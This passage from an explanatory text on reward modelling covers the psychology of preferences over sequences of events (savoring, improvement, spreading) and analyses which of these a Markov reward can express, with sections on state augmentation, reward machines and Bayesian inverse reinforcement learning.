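| D | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 2.8 |

This person prefers B to A and C to D, as the students tended to. With $\sigma=0$ the values would be 0.8, 1.0, 3.2 and 3.4, so the person would prefer to have the French dinner second in both pairs.

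### How well the model fits

Loewenstein and Prelec then asked 52 museum visitors to rate 30 sequences of five weekends on a scale from 1 to 10. Each sequence contained one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. Fitting the model to each person separately gave a positive $\beta$ for 77 percent and a negative $\sigma$ for 67 percent, with averages of 0.28 and −0.13. Every sequence had the same total utility, so these numbers are in rating points and don't measure how much enjoyment anyone would give up for a better order.

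With the value of the moderate weekend fixed halfway between those of the others, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for a discounted sum that could give later weekends more weight, and 0.08 for one that could not. Negative discounting therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and spreading adds to it.

The favorite sequence was moderate, boring, moderate, boring, very enjoyable, with an average rating of 7.3. The steadily rising sequence scored 6.1, and the steadily falling one was rated lowest, at 3.3. The model overrated every sequence with two boring weekends in a row, so people seem to care about neighboring events in a way the model doesn't capture.

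A study with 57 more visitors tested separability directly. It compared sequences that had one weekend in common, which was either boring or very enjoyable. If preferences are additively separable, replacing the shared weekend should not change the ranking. In 29 of 36 comparisons, the ranking moved in the direction expected from a preference for spreading, including 13 of the 14 where the change was statistically significant.

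### A conflict inside the model

In the dinner example, the value of C minus the value of D is $-\beta-\sigma$. The order therefore flips only if $-\sigma$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning the wish for spreading is stronger than the wish for improvement. Changing the value of the lobster dinner can tighten this condition but not relax it. If the lobster dinner is worth the same as the French one, as Loewenstein and Prelec assumed in 1991, $-\sigma$ must exceed three times $\beta$, and the numbers in the table no longer produce a flip.

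But Loewenstein and Prelec expected the opposite. They suggest that the even sequence serves as a reference point and that people are loss averse about it. Separating the positive and negative deviations shows what this means:

$$V=\sum_t u_t+(\beta+\sigma)\sum_t d_t^{+}-(\beta-\sigma)\sum_t d_t^{-}$$

Here $d_t^{+}$ is the size of a positive deviation and $d_t^{-}$ is the size of a negative one. Under loss aversion, people like having the best still to come, so $\beta+\sigma$ is positive. They dislike having the best behind them more strongly, so $\beta-\sigma$ is larger than $\beta+\sigma$. These two conditions imply $\beta>-\sigma>0$. Plans C and D have no negative deviations, and D has twice as much still to come, so a person with these preferences chooses D. The person in the table has $\beta+\sigma=-0.1$ and dislikes both improvement and decline.

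Loewenstein and Prelec also explain the flip in words. People reject plan A because it declines, but once a lobster dinner makes both plans improve, they feel free to enjoy a good first weekend. This reasonable-sounding explanation does not follow from the formula for anyone with a positive $\beta+\sigma$.

The ratings suggest that the problem is real. Of the 52 visitors, 22 had the predicted pattern, against 6.5 expected by chance, and under the basic model none of these 22 would flip. A flip also requires a negative $\sigma$, which only 35 visitors had, so at most 13 of the 52, or 25 percent, could have flipped. In the Yale survey, at least 38 percent flipped. The comparison is rough because these were different people answering different questions.

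A more general version of the model adds discounting. It multiplies both the linear weights and $\sigma$ by a discount function $f$ of the real delay to each event. Loewenstein and Prelec use it to explain the aunt. With two events the spreading term cancels, and a person sees the aunt first if

$$\frac{f(\text{later date})}{f(\text{earlier date})}>\frac{1-\beta/2}{1+\beta/2}$$

For $\beta=0.2$ the right side is 0.82. The discount function $1/(1+0.01t)$, with $t$ in weeks, gives a ratio of about 0.99 for either pair of adjacent weekends and 0.79 for weekends six months apart. Someone with this discount function sees the aunt first in both adjacent pairs and the friends first when the weekends are six months apart.

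Discounting can also reconcile the dinner flip with loss aversion, although Loewenstein and Prelec do not use it for this. With a lobster dinner worth 2, C beats D if the discount function falls by a fraction greater than $\beta+\sigma$ between the first two weekends, and B also beats A if that fraction is smaller than $\beta-\sigma/3$. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\sigma=-0.2$, which fit the loss-aversion pattern, the order flips if the discount function falls by between 10 and 37 percent in one week.

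A discount of ten percent in a week is steep, but a hyperbolic discount function can fall that fast near the present. It would then fall much further over six months, so the same person would choose to see the friends first in the distant pair, as 48 percent of the museum visitors did. The general model can therefore account for these choices if people discount the next few weeks heavily. Nobody measured the students' discount functions, so it is unknown whether they discounted this way.

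### Why people might prefer improvement

Loewenstein and Prelec list several possible causes of the preference for improving sequences and think more than one is at work. Savoring and dread favor leaving the best until last and getting the worst over with. People also adapt to their current situation and judge what comes next against it, so a rising sequence feels like a series of gains and a falling one like a series of losses, which loss aversion makes weigh more heavily. Recency may also contribute, since the end of an experience tends to dominate how people remember it, and they may judge a plan as if looking back on it.

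Savoring applies to a single dinner as well as to a pair, while adaptation and recency apply only to sequences. Only 20 percent of the Harvard students postponed the French dinner when it was offered alone, compared with 57 percent when it was one of a pair, so savoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, ordinary loss aversion does not easily explain the Yale dinners. Plan D is the only one of the four in which no weekend is worse than the one before, so loss-averse people should have especially liked it.

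It is also unclear whether people imagine living through a sequence and adapting to each change, or only notice whether the listed outcomes get better or worse. A reward model for felt adaptation would need to keep track of what the person had grown used to. But if people only respond to the trend in the list, they may feel no adaptation during the events for the model to represent. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which people who ate two jelly beans in a row expected the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it did not.

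Frederick and Loewenstein add another cause, extrapolation. People may reject a salary that falls for five years because they expect it to keep falling afterward, even though the question covers only those five years.

Drawing on reinforcement learning, Gershman (2025) suggests in *Subjective functions* that people seek positive prediction errors, meaning outcomes better than they expected. Before a goal is reached, the prediction error is roughly the rate at which expected value is rising, so an agent that seeks such errors should like rising rewards. But Gershman also shows that if the agent's initial estimate of value stays fixed, the discounted sum of future prediction errors equals the ordinary discounted value minus that estimate. Two sequences with the same starting point share the same initial estimate, so the agent ranks them just as ordinary discounting does. The proposal can explain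 a preference for improvement only if expectations differ between the sequences or change along the way.

### Choosing, allocating and pricing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small surveys in which people compared ready-made sequences of imaginary events. Frederick and Loewenstein suspected that such comparisons draw attention to whether a sequence improves or worsens, and tried other methods.

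One hundred people waiting for jury duty in Pittsburgh were asked to distribute 30 movies, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. About 47 percent of the resulting sequences were flat, 27 percent got worse and 26 percent improved. When 90 MIT students distributed 20 events over five years, 56 percent arranged their headaches so that things improved, but only 12 percent did so for massages and 8 percent for sushi dinners. This fits the evidence that dread is stronger than savoring. The number of massages people put in each year was almost unrelated to the number of headaches, so a single discount factor per person would predict little.

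These results give stronger evidence of preferences for spreading than of preferences for improvement. But Frederick and Loewenstein point out that people may divide things equally across years as a shortcut, without thinking about how the years would feel.

Putting a price on sequences weakened the preference for improvement further. Frederick and Loewenstein repeated the French and Greek dinner question with 340 people. Of those asked which order they preferred, 51 percent chose the improving one, but of those asked which they would pay more for, only 37 percent chose it. The gap was larger when they asked Bostonians about eating three ounces of ketchup for money. Given a choice of dates, 81 percent would eat it that day rather than later. When others named the smallest payment they would accept for each date, only 14 percent asked for less to eat it that day. Pricing probably makes people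 think about interest and the value of having money early, so it is not a neutral measure either. A reward model trained on one kind of question could mispredict answers to another, even if everyone answered carefully.

The time period that a question mentions also affects preferences. Loewenstein and Prelec offered museum visitors two imaginary coupons for expensive dinners. Visitors given no deadline planned to use the second coupon after a median of 8 weeks, while those given a two-year deadline planned to use it after a median of 26 weeks. A deadline only removes options, so it should not make anyone wait longer. In the model, people who want to spread out good events place them closer to the middle of the period they are considering, and mentioning two years lengthens that period.

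### Wages and other money

The best-known evidence that people prefer improving sequences concerns pay. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, asked people to choose between salary paths for the same job. Frederick and Loewenstein report that 83 percent preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000.

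The falling salary is the better deal for anyone who can save. If the yearly steps are equal and savings earn 3 percent, a worker could save the extra early pay, spend what the rising salary would have allowed each year, and have about $630 left at the end. Loewenstein and Sicherman tested whether hearing the reasons for choosing falling pay would change people's minds, and Loewenstein and Prelec report that it had little effect. A later section covers whether preferring the rising salary is a mistake.

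People treat money differently when it comes from no particular source. In *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016) asked 520 British residents to choose between payment plans over three years. About 76 percent preferred £800, £400 and £200 to the same amounts in rising order, and 86 percent preferred three payments of £400 to payments of £200, £400 and £600. Two earlier studies with real payments had also found majorities against rising sequences. Scholten and colleagues then fitted Loewenstein and Prelec's model to the choices. Among the participants it described best, the typical $\beta$ was negative, meaning that they typically disliked improvement. A different model, in which people weigh the total amount against how long it takes to accumulate, fitted most participants better.

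Scholten and colleagues are not certain why the results for wages differ. The wage study used larger sums and showed them as column charts, and people may also expect pay to rise. People can save money but not dinners or visits from friends, so the money results are weak evidence against a preference for improvement in experiences.

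## Which of these preferences a Markov reward can express

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is the idea that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If it held without conditions, a person who savors, or who likes good events spread out, would have an unusual reward function, and a learner with enough data might find it. But Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences over trajectories, and over gambles between trajectories, if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

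### Four axioms about gambles

Four of the axioms come from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing the same outcome into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers a French dinner to a Greek one, for example, also prefers a coin flip between French and home to a coin flip between Greek and home. Continuity means that if someone prefers lobster to French and French to home, then some chance of lobster, with home otherwise, is exactly as good to them as a guaranteed French dinner.

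When these axioms hold, and only then, each trajectory has a utility $u$ such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Time plays no part in the axioms, so $u$ can depend on the order and spacing of events in any way at all. The change in utility at each step $t$ can then serve as the reward, but it may depend on the whole past $h$:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

For example, the utility could be Loewenstein and Prelec's score from the previous section, with $\beta=0.2$ for improvement and $\sigma=-0.3$ for spreading. A French dinner followed by a dinner at home scores 0.75, and adding a lobster dinner raises the score to 2.9, so the reward for the lobster dinner is 2.15. If the first two dinners are swapped, the lobster dinner raises the score from 0.95 to 2.8, so its reward is 1.85. If each week's dinner is one of ten options, the reward for the tenth week's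 dinner could depend on which of a billion sequences of dinners came before it.

Anticipation can also make preferences violate independence. Suppose a person learns on Monday of a one percent chance of bad news on Friday. If dread is proportional to probability, the person feels a hundredth of the full dread whatever happens on Friday, which equals the average from feeling full dread one time in a hundred. But if a one percent chance causes more than a hundredth of the full dread, the gamble is worse than the average of its outcomes. A utility over trajectories can then represent the preference only if the trajectories include the person's beliefs.

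### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step $t$ comes before two different trajectories $A$ and $B$. It limits how far the step can change the strength of the preference between them: the gap in value between $t\cdot A$ and $t\cdot B$ must be $\gamma(t)$ times the gap between $A$ and $B$, where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. Since preferences only rank gambles, Bowling and colleagues write this as an indifference between two gambles:

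$$q\,(t\cdot A)+(1-q)\,B\;\sim\;q\,(t\cdot B)+(1-q)\,A,\qquad\text{where } q=\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

When $\gamma(t)=1$, both gambles are coin flips. Let the step be an evening of waiting, $A$ a bottle of champagne and $B$ a beer. One flip gives champagne tomorrow or beer tonight, and the other gives beer tomorrow or champagne tonight. The axiom holds only if the person is indifferent between the two flips. Someone who would savor waiting for the champagne but not the beer prefers the flip that delays the champagne. Lowering $\gamma$ doesn't help, because the axiom then requires waiting to shrink the difference in value between champagne and beer, and for this person waiting increases it.

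All five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is now whatever comes after the step, and an empty trajectory has utility 0. The formula follows from the axiom in one line, by letting $B$ be the empty trajectory and dividing through by $q$. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 is ordinary discounting, and a $\gamma$ of 0 marks the end of an episode.

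Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers $r$ and $\gamma$ from a person's preferences. It uses only gambles among single steps and single steps repeated twice. These gambles are enough if the axioms hold, but they include no long sequences of different events, so a learner that relied on them would have little chance of detecting that the axioms fail.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier used a simpler axiom, memorylessness, under which putting the same step before two trajectories never changes which one the person prefers. They derive the same formula from it, except that the multiplier can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, is equivalent to memorylessness if the upper limit on $\gamma$ is removed. Savoring and spreading both violate memorylessness,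 while a preference for improvement may violate only the upper limit.

### Savoring

In the numerical example of Loewenstein's model, a brief pleasure was worth 1.00 now, 1.21 in a week and 1.16 in two weeks. Suppose the state records only that the bottle is full, so that every day of waiting is the same step $w$. The person prefers drinking in a week to drinking now. Under memorylessness, adding seven days of waiting before both options should not change this preference, so the person should also prefer drinking in two weeks to drinking in one. But they prefer drinking in one week, since 1.21 is more than 1.16.

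The formula gives the general result. If $V(T)$ is the value of having the event after $T$ days, then $V(T+1)=r(w)+\gamma(w)V(T)$, and subtracting one day's equation from the next gives

$$V(T+1)-V(T)=\gamma(w)^{T}\,\big(V(1)-V(0)\big)$$

The Markov formula produces a single exponential plus a constant, so each extra day of waiting changes value in the same direction, and no choice of $r$ and $\gamma$ makes value rise and then fall. Loewenstein's curve can rise and then fall because it combines two exponentials that shrink at different rates.

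The cap on $\gamma$ also prevents a Markov reward from expressing both savoring and dread when pleasures and pains share the same waiting days. Preferring to wait a day for a pleasure worth 1 requires $r(w)>1-\gamma(w)$, while preferring to have a pain worth $-1$ today rather than tomorrow requires $r(w)<-(1-\gamma(w))$. Both can hold only if $\gamma(w)$ is greater than 1. For example, with $r(w)=0$ and $\gamma(w)=1.1$, waiting a day makes the pleasure worth 1.1 and the pain $-1.1$, but the person would then keep postponing every pleasure.

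If the state includes a count of the days waited, a Markov reward can reproduce the person's choice of when to drink the champagne. If the person discounts by 1 percent a day, champagne on day 7 must earn a reward of 1.30 to be worth 1.21 at the start, and a reward that depends on the count can do this. But this reward assigns the pleasure of anticipation to the day the bottle is opened. If the bottle breaks on the sixth day, the model gives the person nothing for the week, while on Loewenstein's account they have already enjoyed several evenings of anticipation. To place the pleasure when it occurs, the state must include what is coming and how far off it is. For a dental appointment, the date is known in advance, but for a bottle that could be opened any evening, it depends on what the person expects to do.

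Adding to the state does not help with Loewenstein's reverse time inconsistency, in which the drinker plans to drink on day 7 but, when that day comes, puts it off for another week. Bowling and colleagues point out that independence rules out this reversal because it implies that a person's ranking of ways to continue stays the same when a possible past becomes the actual one. The drinker's rankings on day 0 and day 7 conflict, so no single utility function fits both.

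### Improvement

Writing out the formula for three steps shows where the weights come from:

$$u=r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

The weight on each step is the product of the $\gamma$ values before it, so the cap on $\gamma$ prevents weights from rising. In Loewenstein and Prelec's model, a preference for improvement with $\beta=0.2$ gives three events the weights 0.8, 1 and 1.2. Producing these weights would require $\gamma$ values of 1.25 and then 1.2, which the cap rules out.

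One remedy is to add a clock to the state. Then $\gamma$ can stay at 1, and a French dinner earns 0.8 in the first week, 1 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The state must also include the planned length of the sequence, because the weights depend on it. This method can also represent a preference so strong that the first weight is negative, which no product of positive multipliers can.

The other remedy is to allow $\gamma$ above 1, which is harmless over a finite horizon. At $\gamma=1.1$, ten weekly dinners worth 1 each add up to 15.9, and every plan has a definite value. Over an infinite horizon, the sum grows without limit whether the person dines out every week or every other week, so it cannot rank the two. Goods that can be saved for later cause a different problem. Champagne worth 10 tonight is worth 11 tomorrow and 25.9 in ten days. With a deadline, the person drinks it on the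 last day. Without a deadline, waiting another day is always better, but never drinking it is worth nothing, so no plan is best. To prove that some memoryless policy is optimal, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh have to assume that the infinite sums exist.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) allows the discount factor to depend on the state and action, and sometimes to exceed 1, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) had derived similar formulas and concluded that the factor can't exceed 1, but both assumed that utility is bounded over every possible stream of outcomes. Pitis doesn't need this assumption. For example, if the factor is 1.2 or 0.7 with equal chance at each step, it averages 0.95, and expected utility is finite. Utility may grow without bound on a trajectory where the factor is always 1.2, but that trajectory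 has probability zero.

Pitis also proves that, for any preferences of this kind, some ordinary MDP with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1 gives the best plan its true value. That MDP can still give worse plans the wrong values. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff, and can jump down a level but never climb back up. The high path is worth 50, the middle one 0 and the low one 100. Any three-state model with a fixed $\gamma$ that fits the best plans ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one. Demonstrations by an expert who always takes the best option would never reveal this mistake, but a comparison of the two inferior paths would.

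### Spreading

Including the time step in the state does not let a Markov reward express a preference for spreading out good outcomes. Many of the Yale students preferred plan B (home, French, home) to A (French, home, home), but preferred C (French, home, lobster) to D (home, French, lobster). Fixed weights on the weeks cannot produce both preferences, and neither can a separate reward for each dinner in each week. The third dinner is the same within each pair, so its reward cancels, and the two preferences then rank the same first two dinners in opposite orders.

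This argument assumes that the discount doesn't depend on what the person eats. If it did, a French dinner in week two might halve the weight of week three, which would reduce the value of the lobster in D but not in C. The Yale choices alone therefore don't rule out a Markov reward with a clock and a discount that depends on the meal.

Loewenstein and Prelec's model also predicts choices that close the loophole because they depend on the past. With the same $\beta$ and $\sigma$ as before, suppose the first weekend is a visit to the abrasive aunt, worth $-2$. The person then prefers lobster in week two, which scores $-0.2$, to lobster in week three, which scores $-0.4$. If the first weekend was a French dinner instead, lobster scores 2.5 in week two and 2.9 in week three, so the person prefers to wait. The time and the options are the same in both cases, so the person must remember the first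 weekend to choose correctly. This violates memorylessness, and no value of $\gamma$ can fix it.

How much the state must hold depends on whether the person knows the sequence's total enjoyment in advance. If they do, the week, the running total and the planned total are enough to compute how far the sequence deviates from an even one. If they don't, the running total is not enough. A French dinner followed by dinner at home gives the same running total of 1 as the reverse order, but replacing dinner at home with lobster in the third week adds 2.4 to the score in one case and 2.0 in the other. When the total isn't known in advance, the state must in general keep nearly the full list of past enjoyments.

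### Other goals with no Markov reward

The same difficulty arises whenever someone cares how choices fit together. A person who alternates between two offices might want fish for lunch at one and meat at the other, but not mind which way round. If a Markov reward makes both arrangements optimal, then fish and meat are both optimal at each office, so eating fish at both is optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an abstract version of this case. It defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and shows that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can choose any discount factor.

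Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to test whether a reward can express a task in a known, finite environment. The test turns the task into a set of linear inequalities and either finds a reward that satisfies them or reports that there is none. Given the rankings of the four dinner plans, such a test would find the contradiction above. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

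Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a related result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that Markov rewards cannot express some forms of caution. Suppose a person values the square root of their lifetime total reward. Starting from nothing, they prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If they have already collected 100, they prefer the gamble, so the right choice depends on the past. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A Markov reward's return therefore cannot equal the square root or logarithm of another's unless the reward is trivial.

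The theorem covers all trajectories, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole path that led to it.

For many goals of this sort, one extra number is enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a "stock" $c$ to the state, which keeps track of past rewards:

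$$c_{t+1}=\frac{c_t+r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Here $t$ counts time steps, and dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. If the state includes the stock, an agent can act optimally for many goals that depend nonlinearly on the total reward, without remembering anything else about the past. This method was used to train a single agent to finish games of Pong with any requested score within a range.

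Another response is to use several Markov rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that together they can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the two lunch arrangements. Bowling and colleagues object that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

### The smallest repair

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general method for finding the least information about the past that a state must contain. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical situation, every possible continuation has the same value after either one, and both conditions still hold when any further step is added to both. Merging all such histories leaves the smallest memory that allows value to be computed step by step. Pitis had used a looser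 rule, which merges histories if continuations are ranked the same way after each, even if their values differ. He noted that infinitely many states may remain even if the environment has only a few.

Haskell's proof applies to a finite number of periods and to people who don't change their plans merely because time has passed. One example is a person who judges consumption against what they have grown used to. The only memory needed is a habit level, which moves partway toward current consumption each period. The habit level would also cover the felt adaptation that may explain some preferences for improvement.

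The table shows how this idea applies to the preferences discussed so far, assuming that the person has consistent plans and that the original state describes only the present situation.

| Preference | Assumption it breaks | Smallest addition to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Savoring or dreading a certain event | Memorylessness | Days waited, to predict choices; the coming event and the days left, to place the feeling at the right time |
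| Savoring or dreading an uncertain event | Reward does not depend on belief | The person's beliefs about what will happen |
| Improvement | $\gamma$ is at most 1 | A clock and the planned length; nothing if the weights grow by a constant factor and $\gamma$ may exceed 1 |
| Spreading | Additive separability and memorylessness | A clock, the planned length, the running total and the planned total; nearly the full list of past enjoyments if the total is unknown |
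| Judging events against what one is used to | Reward depends only on the present | A habit level |
| Caution about the lifetime total | Memorylessness | The running total of reward |

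## Adding history to the state: reward machines

State augmentation means adding variables to the state until the reward again depends only on the present state and action. Each addition multiplies the number of states, so a learner needs more behavior to cover them. Suppose a person eats out on ten weekends, has ten restaurants to choose from, and enjoys each restaurant's dinner to a degree between 0 and 9, in whole numbers. Every state of the original model then splits into this many versions:

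| Added to the state | Versions of each original state |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The week number | 10 |
| The last two dinners | 111 |
| The week number and total enjoyment so far | 415 |
| Every dinner so far | 1,111,111,111 |

Adding a clock to the state is enough when the reward depends only on the event and its date, as with the rising weights of a preference for improvement. A record of the last two dinners works for someone who gets tired of eating the same thing, but it leaves out a lobster dinner three weeks ago. The running total covers the whole past but loses the order, since a 3 followed by a 6 gives the same total as a 6 followed by a 3. The full history always makes the reward Markov, but it is hard to learn from because no state repeats. Someone who eats out on ten weekends visits ten of the 1.1 billion states, each only once.

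### A running total

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use a running total to infer a person's attitude to risk. As in the square-root example of the previous section, someone who has already collected a lot may take a gamble that they would otherwise refuse. The person in their model picks the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,U\left(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

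where $H$ is the number of steps and $U$ is an increasing curve that gives the value of each possible total. The enlarged state is a pair $(s,y)$, where $y$ is the total so far. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is $U(y+r)$. An ordinary planning algorithm can then find the best policy.

The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with $H$, so Lazzati and Metelli round every reward to a multiple of some small $\epsilon$, which leaves at most about $|S|H/\epsilon$ states. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps and $\epsilon=0.01$, each original state has at most 1,001 versions. Rounding to the nearest multiple then changes the total by at most 0.05.

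Lazzati and Metelli take the reward $r$ as known and infer the utility curve $U$ from behavior. One of their algorithms checks whether a proposed curve fits by measuring how far the observed behavior falls short of the best possible under that curve. The other searches for a curve that fits. Many curves usually fit, and two that fit equally well can lead to entirely different policies once the rewards or transition probabilities change. Demonstrations in several environments narrow the set of curves that fit. Lazzati and Metelli prove that $U$ is unique if the learner knows the person's optimal policies in every possible environment of a given size.

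They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten made choices that depended on how much they had already collected. This is direct evidence that people's behavior is not always Markov. However, the questions listed the different amounts, which may have encouraged people to vary their answers.

The model does not explain why people prefer one order of dinners to another. If nothing is uncertain, the person picks the largest total, whatever the shape of $U$. The Yale plans "French, home, home" and "home, French, home" have the same total, so they rank equally under every $U$, although 84 percent of the students chose the second.

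### What a reward machine is

Often only a few facts about the past affect the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes an agent in a grid world that has to find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, and then take it to a market without stepping into a trap. The agent may wander for thousands of steps, but the reward depends only on whether it has the equipment, which ore it is carrying, and whether the episode is over, so five memory states are enough.

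A reward machine is a finite-state machine that keeps this sort of memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Definitions differ slightly, but a common one has five parts:

$$(N,\ n_0,\ E,\ \delta,\ \rho)$$

$N$ is a finite set of memory states, called nodes to distinguish them from the states of the world, and the machine starts at node $n_0$. $E$ is a set of event labels, such as "found gold". When event $e$ occurs at node $n$, the machine moves to node $\delta(n,e)$ and outputs the reward $\rho(n,e)$. A separate labeling function $L$ assigns an event label to each state of the world.

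Running the machine alongside the original process gives what is called the product. Its states are pairs $(s,n)$ of a world state and a node, and its transitions and rewards are

$$p'\big(s',n' \mid s,n,a\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } n'=\delta(n,L(s'))\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$r'\big(s,n,a,s',n'\big)=\rho\big(n,L(s')\big)$$

The world changes as before, and each new event moves the machine to its next node. The reward depends on the current node and the new event, which are both part of the present step, so it is Markov in the product even when it was not in the original process. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms therefore work unchanged. The product has at most $|S|\times|N|$ states.

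### A machine for three dinners

Loewenstein and Prelec's model scored the four Yale dinner plans 0.5, 0.8, 2.9 and 2.8. Those scores value dinner at home at 0, the French dinner at 1 and the lobster dinner at 2, and put a weight of 0.2 on improvement and −0.3 on unevenness. The following machine has six nodes, named after what the person has eaten so far, and its rewards for each plan add up to the same score.

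| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | French | French | 0.8 |
| Start | Home | Home | 0 |
| French | Home | French–home | 0 |
| Home | French | Home–French | 1.0 |
| French–home | Home | End | −0.3 |
| French–home | Lobster | End | 2.1 |
| Home–French | Home | End | −0.2 |
| Home–French | Lobster | End | 1.8 |

The weights that express a preference for improvement are 0.8, 1 and 1.2 for the three weekends, so the machine can pay this part as it goes along. The rewards in the last four rows combine the third dinner's own value, which is 2.4 for lobster and 0 for home, with a penalty for unevenness. Lobster pays 0.3 less after "home, French" than after "French, home", because in the first case both good dinners come at the end. (The table leaves out events that do not occur in the four plans. With a discount factor below 1, the later rewards would have to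 be larger to compensate.)

The machine can calculate the spreading part of the reward only in the last weekend, because unevenness depends on the total, which includes dinners still to come. After a French dinner in week one, the person is 0.67 ahead of an even share if the third dinner is at home, and the penalty for week one is 0.2. If the third dinner is lobster, the person is exactly level with an even share and the penalty is 0. A designer could have the machine apply an estimated penalty in week one, but any correction would still have to wait until the last weekend. If the person commits to a plan in advance, the machine can give each week's reward in that week.

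If the person can eat any of the three dinners on any weekend, the reward machine needs 13 nodes. There are nine possible histories after two weekends, and only "French, home" and "French, lobster" can share a node, because whichever dinner comes third happens to carry the same penalty after either. A preference for spreading depends on nearly the full list of past enjoyments, so the number of nodes grows almost as fast as the number of histories. The mining task needs only five nodes because most of its history is irrelevant.

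### Searching for a machine that fits

When an observer can see the rewards, learning a machine means finding one that outputs the right reward after each sequence of events. IRL has only the behavior. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, made an early attempt to infer a machine from behavior alone. They score each candidate machine $M$ by its posterior probability, given demonstrations $D$:

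$$P(M\mid D)\ \propto\ P(M)\prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_M(s_i,\sigma_i,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_M(s_i,\sigma_i,a)\big)}$$

Here $\beta$ is again the rationality coefficient, and $\sigma_i$ is the sequence of event labels the expert saw before taking action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. To compute $Q_M$, the program runs the candidate machine on $\sigma_i$ to find the node it reaches, and solves the product as an ordinary MDP. The prior $P(M)$ favors simple machines, in which most events give no reward and leave the node unchanged.

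Earlier Bayesian IRL methods average over many plausible reward functions, but averaging two machines with different transitions makes little sense. Topper and colleagues therefore look for the single most probable machine, using a search method called simulated annealing. The program starts with a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its transitions and rewards at random. It always keeps a change that improves the fit, and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, to avoid getting stuck. Over time it makes smaller changes and accepts fewer that worsen the fit.

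They tested the method in three grid worlds. In the first, the expert has to reach a charging station without touching lava, and has to dry off first if it gets wet. In the second, it has to bring coffee to an office without hitting any decorations. The third adds a choice between weak coffee, worth 1, and strong coffee, worth 2. After inferring a machine, they trained a new agent on its rewards and measured how much true reward that agent collected per episode.

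| Grid world | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | New agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agent could beat the expert because the simulated expert made random mistakes, while the new agent optimized fully. These scores show that the inferred machines were good enough to act on in the same grid worlds, which is a weaker result than recovering the true machine. The program was also given the number of nodes and the possible reward values. Nobody would know either of these for a real person, and the search space grows quickly. For the 13-node dinner machine, there are about $10^{43}$ ways to fill in the transitions alone.

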